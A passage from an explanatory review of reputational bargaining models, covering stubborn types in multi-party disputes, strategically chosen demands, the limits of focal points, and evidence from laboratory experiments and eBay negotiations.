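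Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser show that all three reputations must be equal by the time A begins to concede. B's reputation would take 52 days to reach 0.08, but C's would take 69. C therefore has to catch up by conceding to both opponents at the start with probability 0.29, even though she is more likely to be stubborn than B. If A's dispute with C were worth three times as much, this probability would rise to 0.58 and B's payoff to 0.52. B thus benefits from C's bigger dispute with A, and Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that small creditors who hold out against an indebted government may benefit in a similar way.

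The payoffs in the table do not change if we divide all three priors by the same number, so C still loses 0.1 when the chance that anyone is stubborn is tiny. However, if she is at least as likely to be stubborn as either opponent, the payoffs are the same as in separate disputes. But if outsiders see only that two sides have settled, and not who conceded, even a settlement in C's favour makes her look more likely to be rational. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that she can then lose even if she started with the strongest reputation.

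In their model, every player has the same demand and discount rate. This is the special case in which Abreu and Gul's ratio still matters as the priors vanish, so C's loss may be less robust to vanishing priors if players can also imitate types that make more moderate demands.

### When stubborn types choose their demands

Abreu and Gul take the stubborn types' demands as given. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets stubborn types choose their demands strategically, although they still cannot concede afterwards. A politician, for example, may choose what to promise in public but be unable to back down later. The two players announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to less than 1, each player is equally likely to get her own demand or what the other's demand leaves.

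In one equilibrium, each player is stubborn with probability 0.1, and both types choose randomly between demanding 1/3 and 4/5. A rational player expects to get 0.371, less than the 0.5 that each would get if everybody demanded half. But if she alone demanded half, opponents who had demanded 4/5 would conclude that she was rational and refuse to concede, so she would get about 0.34.

As stubborn types become rare, equilibria of this kind can give the players any payoff between 0 and one half. If the two demands are α₁ and α₂, with α₁ the lower, the payoff approaches

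1/2 − (1/2 − α₁)² / (α₂ − 1/2).

This is 0.41 for demands of 1/3 and 4/5, and 0.14 for demands of 0.1 and 0.95. In other equilibria, the stubborn type demands less than the rational type, because two stubborn players with incompatible demands would never agree. A long dispute is then a sign that both players are rational.

Sanktjohanser then adds a type that always demands half, as in Abreu and Gul's model, so opponents can no longer dismiss a demand for half as a sign of rationality. When both kinds of stubborn type become rare, payoffs in every convergent sequence of pooling equilibria (where rational and stubborn types make the same demands) approach one half. Away from that limit, other outcomes remain possible if the new type is rare enough compared with stubborn players who choose their demands. The prediction of an equal split therefore depends on some people insisting on half whether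 or not it is in their interest.

In a 1994 model by Kambe, which Abreu and Gul discuss, players choose their demands first and may then become committed to them. Because commitment comes after the demand, an unusual demand reveals nothing about whether the player can back down. The limiting payoffs are the same as in Abreu and Gul's model.

### Is half a focal demand?

People who insist on half are easy to imagine, because an equal split is an obvious focal point in Schelling's sense. But focal points may work less well when the players' interests conflict. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had subjects play coordination games in which one option had a more prominent label. Subjects coordinated often when both players earned the same from either option. When the payoffs differed even slightly, the labels lost much of their effect and subjects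 often failed to coordinate. How they failed depended on the size of the difference, in ways that suggested they were reasoning only a few steps ahead about each other.

Schelling's heads-or-tails results also suggest that players coordinate somewhat less often when their interests conflict. Two people drawn at random from his sample would have matched 76 percent of the time when both earned the same, but only 58 percent when one preferred heads and the other tails. In the mixed equilibrium of the game with conflicting preferences, the players would match 48 percent of the time.

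Raising the stakes does not solve this problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made subjects more likely to coordinate on the prominent label when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric. In the asymmetric games, coordination stayed close to the mixed-equilibrium rate.

These results concern labels, whereas an equal split stands out because of the payoffs themselves. The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* makes this distinction and notes that people may choose an equal division because they like equality, not because they expect others to notice it. That makes equal splits a poor test of Schelling's theory. But a taste for equality helps Abreu and Gul's theory, because someone who dislikes unequal splits enough to refuse anything below half is the stubborn type that the equal-split result assumes.

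A prominent label is a much weaker reason to expect a stubborn type. If a small difference in payoffs makes people abandon the label, few are likely to insist on it through a costly dispute.

### Stubborn bargainers in experiments and on eBay

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments. Subjects first made demands and then, if these were incompatible, decided when to concede. The experimenters introduced obstinate types with fixed demands to see whether other subjects would copy those demands.

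Subjects imitated the induced types, as the theory predicts. But they made aggressive demands more often and had longer conflicts than it predicts. Some subjects also behaved like "complementary" types, whose opening demands gave the induced types what they wanted.

These findings may be connected, since a subject has more reason to make a high demand if some opponents will accept it at once. Higher demands also lead to longer conflicts in Abreu and Gul's model. With a discount rate of 1 percent a day, the average wait is about 25 days if both sides demand 0.6 and about 67 days if both demand 0.7. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser interpret the aggressive demands and long conflicts as signs that subjects were more obstinate than the model assumes. Their interpretation resembles the homemade priors in the lending experiments, but extra obstinacy alone would not slow concessions in the model. If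 both sides demand 0.6, a rational player still concedes just fast enough to keep their side's overall concession rate at 2 percent a day, whatever the priors are. More stubborn types would mainly increase the number of disputes that never end.

The imitation is the clearest support for the theory, and it occurred in an experiment where the researchers deliberately introduced the stubborn types. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer conclude that the model is most useful where the source of obstinate behaviour is well established. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a known stubborn type than of which types exist outside the laboratory.

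Data from eBay give some idea of how stubborn bargainers behave in real markets. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a study by Backus and colleagues in which only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many failed after a delay. Send and Serena (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining*, studied millions of eBay negotiations and called a seller stubborn if she demanded the same price more than once. Sellers who had been stubborn before were more likely to be stubborn again, which fits the idea of a lasting type. But sellers were also more likely to be stubborn if the buyer's counter-offer was particularly generous or tough.

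Abreu and Gul's stubborn types do not react to offers in this way, and such differences can affect the result. Abreu and Gul give the example of a type that demands a certain share but would secretly accept 80 percent of it. The other side might then offer the lower amount. A stubborn player would accept it, but a rational player might reject it to reveal that she is rational and so get a better deal. The exact rules about who makes offers and when could then matter again.
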